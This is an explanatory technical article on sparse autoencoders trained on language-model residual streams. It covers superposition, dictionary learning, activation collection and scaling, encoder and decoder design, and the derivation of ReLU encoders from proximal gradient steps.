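# Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream: encoder, decoder, ReLU and TopK activations, and the training objective

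## What a sparse autoencoder is meant to find in the residual stream

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Its two layers are an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns one vector of the language model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that a person can say what each direction stands for. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a direction for words beginning with "w" in a small open model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial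 model from Anthropic. Both groups took their vectors from a part of the subject model (the language model under study) called the residual stream.

### One vector per token

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by giving each token a vector of d numbers, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's; MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token's vector separately. Neither kind replaces the vector. Each reads it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for this running total. After ℓ layers it is

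$$x = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell,$$

where e is the embedding and each o is what one attention or MLP layer added.

The number of dimensions d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but this is small compared with the number of neurons that use the residual stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream, and about 100 more have yet to read from it.

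The individual coordinates of a residual-stream vector are probably not the right units to interpret, because every layer reads and writes the stream through linear maps. One could rotate the whole space, adjust those maps to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates. The residual stream is therefore said to have no privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron individually, but interpreting them one at a time also works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the residual-stream coordinate that best represented an apostrophe was also polysemantic, with different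 information at different ranges of its value.

### Two hypotheses about features

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents features, meaning properties of the input such as sentiment or the language of a passage, as directions in activation space. These directions need not line up with single coordinates. Under this hypothesis, the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions, where each weight is how strongly that feature is present. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit firmly to any.

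*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, days of the week and months of the year lie on circles, which a single direction cannot represent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but grants that directions approximate many human-interpretable features well over a useful range. The weak version has plenty of support, but almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis unless one specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data.

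Their survey gives an example of how much the definition matters. Researchers trained linear probes (simple linear classifiers) on the activations of a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The first probes, for black against white pieces, reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence against linearity. Later probes, for "my piece" against "your piece", reached 99%. The activations did encode the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by its color. An unsupervised method like the SAE is appealing partly because nobody has to guess the right description in advance, though it still assumes that the encoding is linear.

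The second hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but when d is large it can fit vastly more that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with one another. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too.

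Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress five synthetic features into two numbers and then recover them, using a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero) at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented extra ones in the same plane, even though they interfered with each other. A version without the ReLU never represented more than two features. The experiment shows only that this can happen with synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

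Rarity matters because interference adds up over the features that are active together. Suppose there are n features, of which at most s are active on any token, with strengths between −1 and 1. The inner product of x with feature i's direction gives the feature's true strength plus one error term for each other active feature. If no two directions have an inner product larger than ε/s in absolute value, the errors total at most ε. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this argument to show that, for a fixed ε, a number of dimensions on the order of s² log n is enough, so n can grow exponentially with d. They also prove that linear read-out requires a number of dimensions close to quadratic in s. With an arbitrary nonlinear decoding procedure, on the order of s log(n/s) dimensions would be enough. These results show that superposition could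 work at scale, but not how far trained language models use it.

### Undoing the sum

If superposition is real, there are more feature directions than dimensions, so the equations alone cannot determine the weight of each feature in x. For example, in two dimensions with three directions, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) equals both 3a + 4b and 5c. Any weighted average of these two sums also equals (3, 4), so infinitely many sets of weights produce the same vector.

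If we also assume that only one direction is active, the only answer is 5c. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states the general condition that if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, at most one combination of s or fewer directions can produce a given x. If two different combinations gave the same x, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s directions that sums to zero, which linear independence rules out.

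The sparsity assumption has to be strict enough for the dimension of the space. If two directions can be active in the toy example, the ambiguity returns, since a + 2b is the same vector as ⅔b + 5/3c. Both sums use two directions, so counting active directions can't determine which pair produced the vector.

Even a unique answer can be hard to find. Finding the combination with the fewest active directions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The usual workaround is to minimise the sum of the absolute weights instead of the number of nonzero weights. In the example, 3a + 4b has a sum of 7 and 5c has a sum of 5, so minimising the sum gives the same answer. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad review conditions under which practical methods provably find the sparsest solution in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*.

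In a language model, the directions are unknown as well as the weights, so we have to learn both together from a large number of vectors. This is called sparse dictionary learning, and it predates the transformer by two decades. The dictionary is the full set of directions, and it is overcomplete when there are more directions than dimensions.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote each 16 × 16-pixel patch of photographs of natural scenes as a weighted sum of 192 basis functions. They minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. One of the penalties they tried was the absolute value, which is the L1 penalty of later SAEs. The algorithm alternated between solving for each patch's best weights by iterative minimisation and adjusting the basis functions slightly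 to reduce the remaining error. The learned functions were small oriented edge detectors, much like the response patterns of simple cells in the visual cortex. They had first run the algorithm on artificial images built from known components, and it recovered those components. That check has no direct counterpart in a language model, where the true features are unknown. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) took up the overcomplete case, which superposition requires.

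Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the iterative solver with a single pass through an encoder that keeps only the k largest hidden values, and tested it on images of handwritten digits and toys. Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied dictionary learning to a transformer. Still using an iterative solver, they fitted one dictionary to the outputs of all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. One direction alone distinguished the verb "left" from the word's other uses about as well as a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. In 2022, Lee Sharkey and co-workers found that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover directions planted in synthetic data. Cunningham and colleagues built on that result in 2023 and trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M,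 two small open models with d of 512 and 1,024. Within weeks, Bricken and colleagues published a parallel study using the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. Unlike the residual stream, those activations have a privileged basis, so the study's findings do not automatically apply to the residual stream.

Replacing the solver with an encoder deliberately gives up accuracy. Bricken and colleagues first tried classic dictionary-learning methods but dropped them for two reasons. The first was scale, since they wanted to train on 8 billion activation vectors. The second was that a powerful solver might extract features that the subject model cannot access, and those would explain nothing about its behaviour. An encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model can plausibly use the features the encoder finds. Later bounds from Garg and colleagues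 lend this concern some support, showing that unrestricted decoding can recover far more from a vector than a linear read-out can.

### Notation and measurements

The encoder takes the residual-stream vector x of one token, which has d dimensions, and computes a list z of m latent activations. The decoder turns z into the reconstruction x̂, a weighted sum of m decoder directions plus a constant vector. In the overcomplete case, m is larger than d, often many times larger.

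Each of the m hidden units in the autoencoder, which is trained after the subject model, is called a latent. A feature is something the subject model supposedly represents, and whether a given latent matches one is an empirical question. Many papers, including Templeton and colleagues', call the latents features, which is convenient but assumes that they match. The experimenter chooses m, but the number of features, n, is unknown.

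Five quantities recur in the literature. In the formulas, E is the average over tokens, x̄ is the mean activation vector, and L is the subject model's next-token prediction loss.

| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | $\mathbb{E}\,\#\{i : z_i \neq 0\}$ | Latents active per token |
| L1 | $\mathbb{E}\,\sum_i \lvert z_i \rvert$ | Total size of the latent activations |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ | Reconstruction error |
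| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 \,/\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2$ | Error relative to always guessing the mean |
| Loss recovered | $(L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{SAE}}) \,/\, (L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{model}})$ | Prediction quality that survives the swap of x for x̂ |

L0 counts the active latents, while L1 sums their absolute values. If two latents are active with values 3 and 1, L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. Halving both values reduces L1 to 2 but leaves L0 unchanged. Researchers care about sparsity as measured by L0, and L1 serves as a substitute that gradient descent can optimize.

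Mean squared error depends on the scale of the activations, and some implementations also divide it by the activation dimension d, so raw values from different papers can rarely be compared. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) does not depend on scale. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the mean activation. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token, which is an FVU of at most 0.35.

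An SAE with a low FVU can still damage the model's predictions, because a small error may fall on the part of x that later layers depend on. Loss recovered tests for this directly by running the subject model with x̂ in place of x and measuring how much worse its predictions get. Many papers take L_base from a run with the activations set to zero, but Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well by comparison. Their own largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by that measure, but a language model trained from scratch could reach the same loss with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

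## Choosing, collecting and scaling the activation vectors

An SAE trains on a large set of activation vectors. To collect them, researchers run the subject model on text with its weights frozen and record x for each token after a chosen layer. They shuffle the vectors so that those from one document end up far apart, rescale them, and pass them to the SAE in batches of a few thousand. In large runs, the SAE usually trains on each vector only once. Some of these steps change what the SAE learns because they determine how much each vector counts in the loss.

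### Which layer to record

Layer numbers in this literature usually count blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Templeton and colleagues recorded the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find interesting, abstract features. They preferred the residual stream to MLP activations partly because it has fewer dimensions, so the SAE takes less compute to train and run. They also hoped to reduce cross-layer superposition, which *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes as a single feature spread over latents in several layers. If two MLP layers each compute part of a feature, an SAE on either one gets only that part. The residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers, so an SAE trained on it can in theory find the whole feature, except for any part that later layers add.

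Gao and colleagues collected activations from deeper layers, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer that contained many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Their early SAEs on the last layer of GPT-2 small were qualitatively worse. When they compared layers in that model, no single layer was best. Latents from earlier layers were easier to explain as patterns of tokens, while later layers were better for recovering features they had listed in advance.

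Large public releases avoid having to choose a layer by covering all of them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) does this for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. McDougall and colleagues covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models but trained their widest dictionaries, with about a million latents, at only four depths: 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model.

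Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more in the residual stream than at MLP or attention outputs, although the FVU was roughly the same. They reason that everything passes through the stream, whereas one layer's output is a small part of it, so even a large error in that output is a small error in the stream. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attention outputs did worst in Qwen3-1.7B. The two groups recorded attention outputs on opposite sides of the attention layer's final linear map, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

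### One dictionary for all layers

SAEs trained separately on each layer learn separate dictionaries, which makes it hard to match a latent at layer 10 to one at layer 11. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead trained one SAE on the vectors from every layer, mainly using the Pythia models. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, so the input still has d dimensions, and 10 million tokens passing through 24 layers give 240 million examples. This takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same tokens. Because the vectors' norms grow with depth, minimising plain squared error would have given more weight to the late layers, so they standardised the vectors and minimised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

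On any one token, a latent was usually active at a single layer, but over a sample of 10 million tokens, latents were active at several layers. The variance of the layer at which a latent was active was about 100 times greater across tokens than within one token. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward.

A possible explanation is that the same feature points in a different direction at each depth. To test this, Lawson and colleagues first passed the vectors through a "tuned lens", a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's vectors into the format of the final layer. This did not qualitatively change the results. In larger models, more latents were active at several layers, and vectors at adjacent layers were more alike.

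McDougall and colleagues handle directions that change between layers with a crosscoder, a variant trained on one token's vectors from several layers together. In their version, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each.

### Collecting and shuffling

Most groups use text similar to the subject model's own training data. Lieberum and colleagues sampled from the distribution used to pretrain the first Gemma models. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained a set of SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, used a public mixture of web pages, code, books and papers. Chat models call for different text. McDougall and colleagues used the Gemma 3 chat models to generate responses to real users' prompts, then continued training their SAEs for the base models.

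Shuffling matters because vectors from the same document are highly correlated. Without it, a batch of 4,096 vectors might come from four documents of 1,024 tokens, and the SAE would adjust to those four before training on the next. Anthropic warns in an engineering post that SAEs can otherwise learn "spurious, order-dependent patterns". Shuffling is hard only when the data doesn't fit in memory. *Llama Scope* used a buffer of vectors that was refilled and reshuffled at intervals. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled vectors in groups of about a million. They suspect that a perfect shuffle would make little difference, but they did not check systematically.

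Activations take up a lot of space because every token becomes a long vector. In Gemma 2 9B, d is 3,584, so at four bytes per number, 8 billion tokens from a single layer take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes in total, roughly 200 times as much. They calculated that storing vectors for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Storage is therefore usually cheaper when researchers want to train many SAEs on the same data.

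Once the activation vectors are stored on disk, reading them back is the bottleneck. An SAE has only two layers and trains quickly, so a single run on Gemma 2 9B needs to read more than a gibibyte per second. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a similar requirement for one eight-GPU machine, which is why the researchers shuffled their data on disk beforehand. Collecting activations has become feasible even for very large models. The interpretability company Goodfire modified the software that serves Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and gathered 3 billion activations from it overnight.

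### Two scaling conventions

The length of a raw activation vector can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and between models. One convention multiplies the whole dataset by a single constant. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the version

$$x = c\,x_{\text{raw}}, \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{\text{raw}} \rVert_2},$$

which makes the average norm √d, so that a typical coordinate is around 1 in size. Templeton and colleagues set the average squared norm to d, which is nearly the same. Lieberum and colleagues also use one constant, but they set the average squared norm to 1.

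Multiplying all activation vectors by a single constant c preserves their directions and relative lengths, and one can remove the scaling after training. For a ReLU SAE, dividing the encoder and decoder biases by c makes the SAE work on raw activations, with its latent activations also divided by c.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scale each vector separately:

$$x = \frac{x_{\text{raw}} - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\lVert x_{\text{raw}} - \mu \mathbf{1} \rVert_2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_{\text{raw},j}.$$

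Here **1** is the vector of d ones, and μ is the average of one vector's own coordinates, not the dataset's mean activation vector x̄. Every x now has length 1, which discards information because vectors that differed only in length become identical. Gao and colleagues argue that this normalisation matches how the subject model uses the stream, because each layer normalises the vector before using it. Putting a reconstruction back into the raw stream requires saving μ and the norm for each token and reversing the calculation.

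The conventions also weight tokens differently. Suppose two raw vectors have lengths 10 and 100, with μ = 0 for both, and the SAE's reconstruction error is 10% of each vector's length. The squared errors are 1 and 100, and multiplying both vectors by the same constant preserves this ratio. After per-vector scaling, both squared errors are 0.01.

### How scale affects λ and k

With an L1 penalty, the SAE minimises squared error plus λ times the sum of the latent activations. Suppose that the decoder directions have length 1 and that we multiply every x by c. For any solution to the original problem, multiplying the latent activations and the biases by c gives the matching solution to the new one. With a new coefficient λ′, its loss on a token is

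$$\lVert cx - c\hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda' \sum_i \lvert c z_i \rvert = c^2 \left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda'}{c} \sum_i \lvert z_i \rvert \right].$$

The factor c² in front does not affect which solution is best, so the trade-off between error and sparsity stays the same only if λ′ = cλ. If we make the activations ten times larger and leave λ unchanged, the penalty has a tenth of its former effect.

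A value of λ therefore means little unless the scaling is also given, as Templeton and colleagues point out about their value of 5. In a model with d = 4,096, λ = 5 at a typical norm of 64 is equivalent to about 0.08 at a norm of 1. Lieberum and colleagues penalise the number of active latents rather than their sum. That number does not change when the activations are multiplied by c, so their coefficient would have to be multiplied by c² to keep the same balance with the reconstruction error.

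A TopK activation keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token. Multiplying all the pre-activations by a positive c does not change their order, and the reconstruction error is the only term in the loss, so k does not need to change with the scale. Gao and colleagues note that full independence from scale would in theory also require adjusting the learning rate of one bias vector, but they found a very wide range of values works.

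Anthropic said it fixed the norm at √d so that a given λ would mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. Fixing the norm removes differences in overall scale but not in how compressible the activations are. In Anthropic's runs on a four-layer model, with λ = 5 and 131,072 latents in both cases, an SAE on the residual stream had about 33 active latents per token and one on an MLP layer had about 70.

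### The first token and other outliers

Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's residual-stream vector is more than ten times as long as the others. At the same relative error, it contributes over 100 times as much squared error. The extra length seems to have little to do with the token itself. Attention layers at later positions attend to the first token when there is nothing in particular to retrieve. The unusually large values in its vector are called massive activations, and they can also make the learned latents less reproducible.

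Many groups leave these vectors out. Lieberum and colleagues and *Llama Scope* exclude the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. The Qwen Team instead discards vectors with extremely large norms, which in two of its models occur most often at the first token. Gao and colleagues reduce the vectors' influence by scaling each one separately, which gives the first token no more weight than any other.

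Dropping the first position does not work for every model. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the share of variance along the first principal component. Excluding the first position reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so outliers must occur at later positions too. Filtering by norm is safer for such a model. The Qwen Team does not give its cutoff, but Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on the Qwen-Scope models. All three removed about 0.8% of the vectors in the early and middle layers tested, so the exact cutoff hardly matters there.

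The subject model's predictions do depend on the vectors that this removes. Gao and colleagues found that replacing the first token's vector with its reconstruction damaged predictions more than replacing vectors at other positions, even though the normalised error was lower. An SAE that never trained on such vectors cannot be expected to reconstruct them well, and Lieberum and colleagues leave special tokens out of their evaluations as well.

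### A complete recipe

Delisle and Tan describe their procedure in full. These are their standard settings for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles), passages of up to 128 tokens |
| Site | Residual stream after layer 16 of 32, counting from 0; d = 4,096 |
| Data | 5 million vectors, excluding padding |
| Scaling | Subtract the mean vector of the dataset; no change of length |
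| Latents | m = 4d = 16,384 |
| Activation | TopK with k = 64 |
| Batches | 20,000 batches of 4,096 vectors, sampled with replacement |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.0003 |

They could leave the vectors at their original lengths because k does not depend on scale. They kept the special tokens, as one would in a study of outliers. The 20,000 batches contained about 82 million draws from 5 million vectors, so the SAE trained on each vector about 16 times on average.

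Five million is small by current standards. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used up to 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion for their narrowest dictionaries and 16 billion for their widest. Delisle and Tan were comparing random seeds, so they needed many SAEs rather than one very good one. By default, they trained five with these settings on each of ten models.

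## What the encoder and the decoder each compute

An SAE applies one formula to encode each activation vector and another to decode the result:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder's activation function σ is either ReLU or TopK, which sets all but the k largest values to zero. The other operations in the encoder and decoder are matrix multiplication and addition.

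| Symbol | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $x,\ \hat{x}$ | d | The activation vector and its reconstruction |
| $W_{\text{enc}}$ | m × d | Has one row per latent, which gives that latent's score |
| $b_{\text{enc}}$ | m | Raises or lowers each latent's score by a fixed amount |
| $z$ | m | Latent activations |
| $W_{\text{dec}}$ | d × m | Has one column per latent, its decoder direction |
| $b_{\text{dec}}$ | d | Added to every reconstruction and subtracted from every input |

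Delisle and Tan set d = 4,096 and m = 16,384, so each matrix holds about 67 million numbers and the two biases together hold 20,480.

A latent's score before σ is its pre-activation. For latent i, it is the inner product of row i of W_enc, written w_i, with the centred input x − b_dec, plus entry i of b_enc. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) writes the inner product as

$$w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

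where θ_i is the angle between the two vectors. The score therefore depends on the length of the input as well as its direction. A very long vector can activate a latent whose encoder row it matches poorly, which is another reason to treat outlier tokens with care.

With ReLU, a latent is active for exactly the inputs on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with TopK, where a latent with a positive score is still inactive if k others score higher. A latent's active region under TopK lies on the same side of the boundary but may consist of several separate pieces.

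### What the biases do

The decoder bias b_dec is the reconstruction when no latent is active. If the activations are not centred on zero, an SAE without this bias must keep some latents active on nearly every token to supply the average. Subtracting b_dec from the input leaves the encoder only the deviation from b_dec. Bricken and colleagues initialized b_dec to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors.

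The encoder bias b_enc sets each latent's threshold. If a ReLU latent's bias is −20, the latent is active only when the inner product exceeds 20. A negative bias therefore filters out weak interference from overlapping features.

Some SAEs leave out the subtraction at the input and compute z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses this form. It can represent exactly the same functions, because

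$$W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}),$$

and the expression in brackets is just another vector of m biases. Any difference must come from training. With the subtraction, a gradient step that moves b_dec also shifts every latent's score; without it, the scores stay where they were.

There is little evidence on whether this matters. Bricken and colleagues report that their autoencoder failed on toy problems until they added a learned bias at both the input and the output. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) found in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that biases made no significant difference to SAEs trained on synthetic data. But they drew the feature strengths from a distribution centred on zero, so the data had no nonzero average for b_dec to supply.

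### A worked example in two dimensions

The directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example can serve as the decoder directions of an SAE with d = 2 and m = 3. All the biases are zero, and the input is again x = (3, 4), which equals 5c.

The simplest encoder uses the decoder directions as its rows, so W_enc is the transpose of W_dec. The scores are then 3, 4 and 5. All three are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the reconstruction is 3a + 4b + 5c = (6, 8), twice the input. Latent c has the right activation, and the error comes from latents a and b, which are active only because their directions overlap with c.

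Now make the encoder rows five times longer and give each latent an encoder bias of −20. The scores become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 20 \\ 20 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -5 \\ 0 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After ReLU only c is active, with value 5, and the reconstruction is exactly (3, 4). This encoder is also exact on 5a and 5b, but it fails at other strengths:

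| Input | Rows equal to decoder directions, no bias | Rows five times longer, biases of −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2c = (1.2, 1.6) | Scores 1.2, 1.6, 2; output (2.4, 3.2) | Scores −14, −12, −10; output (0, 0) |
| 5c = (3, 4) | Scores 3, 4, 5; output (6, 8) | Scores −5, 0, 5; output (3, 4) |
| 10c = (6, 8) | Scores 6, 8, 10; output (12, 16) | Scores 10, 20, 30; output (28, 44) |

At strength 2, the feature is present but no latent is active, because the threshold that removes the interference from a strong feature also removes a weak feature. At strength 10, even the interference is above the threshold. Latent c also overshoots, because its activation rises by 5 for every unit of strength.

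### Why the encoder and decoder weights are not tied

Tying the weights means forcing W_enc to be the transpose of W_dec, which halves the number of weights to learn. Cunningham and colleagues did this in 2023, and Mendoza-Smith (2026) did it in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* so that dictionaries take less storage. Most SAEs learn the two matrices separately, though some start training with W_enc set to the transpose of W_dec.

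The example shows one drawback of tying. If the encoder rows must equal the decoder directions, which have length 1, then a bias of −4 on each latent gives scores of −1, 0 and 1. Only c is active, as it should be, but its value is 1 instead of 5. To get the right value as well, the encoder row for c has to be longer than its decoder direction.

An encoder row may also need to point in a different direction from its latent's decoder vector. Suppose only one feature is active at a time. Latent a should equal the strength of feature a and be zero when b or c is active. The row (1, −0.75) achieves this at every strength without a bias, because its inner products with a, b and c are 1, −0.75 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The row (−4/3, 1) does the same for latent b. Both rows tilt away from c, and their cosine similarities with their own decoder directions are 0.8 and 0.6.

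The encoder needs a direction that separates a feature from its neighbours, so it may tilt away from the feature's actual direction. The decoder direction should not tilt with it, because the decoder has to add the feature's actual direction to the reconstruction, whatever else lies nearby. If all the feature directions were at right angles, the encoder and decoder could use the same vector, but features in superposition are not all at right angles.

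Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on the MLP activations of a one-layer model and found three latents that responded to different kinds of base64 text, a format that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The latents had similar decoder directions. Their encoder rows were also similar but pointed further apart, which helped to distinguish the three kinds of string. The researchers offer this as intuition and anecdotal evidence, and say they did not rigorously ablate their design choices.

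Neel Nanda's replication of the work by Bricken and colleagues found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5 across a whole dictionary. Like them, Nanda used MLP activations from a one-layer model, so the number may not carry over to the residual stream. For residual-stream SAEs, Liu and Deng (2026) report in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the mean similarity was about 0.8 in most layers of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and about 0.55 in early layers. The similarity was well below the Gemma values throughout the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

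Liu and Deng argue for interpreting each latent by both its encoder and decoder vectors, since the encoder reads from the residual stream and the decoder writes to it. They compared encoder rows with the subject model's input embeddings to see which tokens would activate each latent, and decoder directions with the output weights to see which next tokens each latent would promote. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of latents whose decoder directions promoted a coherent group of tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share whose encoder rows matched a coherent group of tokens started very high but was negligible after the first third of the model. Looking only at decoder directions would therefore miss most of what could be interpreted in the early layers.

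Setting one latent activation z_i to zero subtracts z_i times its decoder direction from the reconstruction, so this intervention tests only what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Liu and Deng zeroed latents whose decoder directions promoted a coherent group of tokens. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing such a latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison latent that was active on the same token. Showing what a latent detects requires separate evidence, because its decoder direction may match a feature that the encoder almost never detects.

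### The encoder as one step of sparse coding

The encoder's formula looks arbitrary, but it follows from an older method. In sparse coding, the decoder is fixed and the task is to find the best z for one input x:

$$\min_z \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where R is a function that favours sparse z. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that common SAE encoders are the first step of a standard way to solve this problem, the proximal gradient method.

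Each step of that method has two parts. The first moves z a short way in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared error. The second applies the proximal operator, which takes a vector u and returns the best compromise between staying close to u and having a low penalty:

$$\text{prox}_r(u) = \arg\min_v \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u \rVert_2^2 + r(v).$$

With step size μ, the whole update is

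$$z_{\text{new}} = \text{prox}_{\mu\lambda R}\big(z - \mu\, W_{\text{dec}}^\top (W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} - x)\big).$$

Starting from z = 0 with μ = 1, the first update simplifies to

$$z = \text{prox}_{\lambda R}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^\top (x - b_{\text{dec}})\big).$$

This is an SAE encoder with tied weights, an input bias and no encoder bias. A single step gives only a rough solution, so Zhu and colleagues replace the transpose of W_dec with a separate matrix, add a learned encoder bias, and train both to make that one step as good as possible.

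The choice of R determines the activation function. Take the L1 penalty first, with the added condition that no activation is negative. The problem then splits into a separate one for each latent, which is to minimise ½(v − u)² + λv over v ≥ 0. The derivative is v − u + λ, so the minimum is at v = u − λ if that is positive and at v = 0 otherwise. Therefore

$$v = \text{ReLU}(u - \lambda),$$

which is a ReLU whose bias is shifted down by λ.

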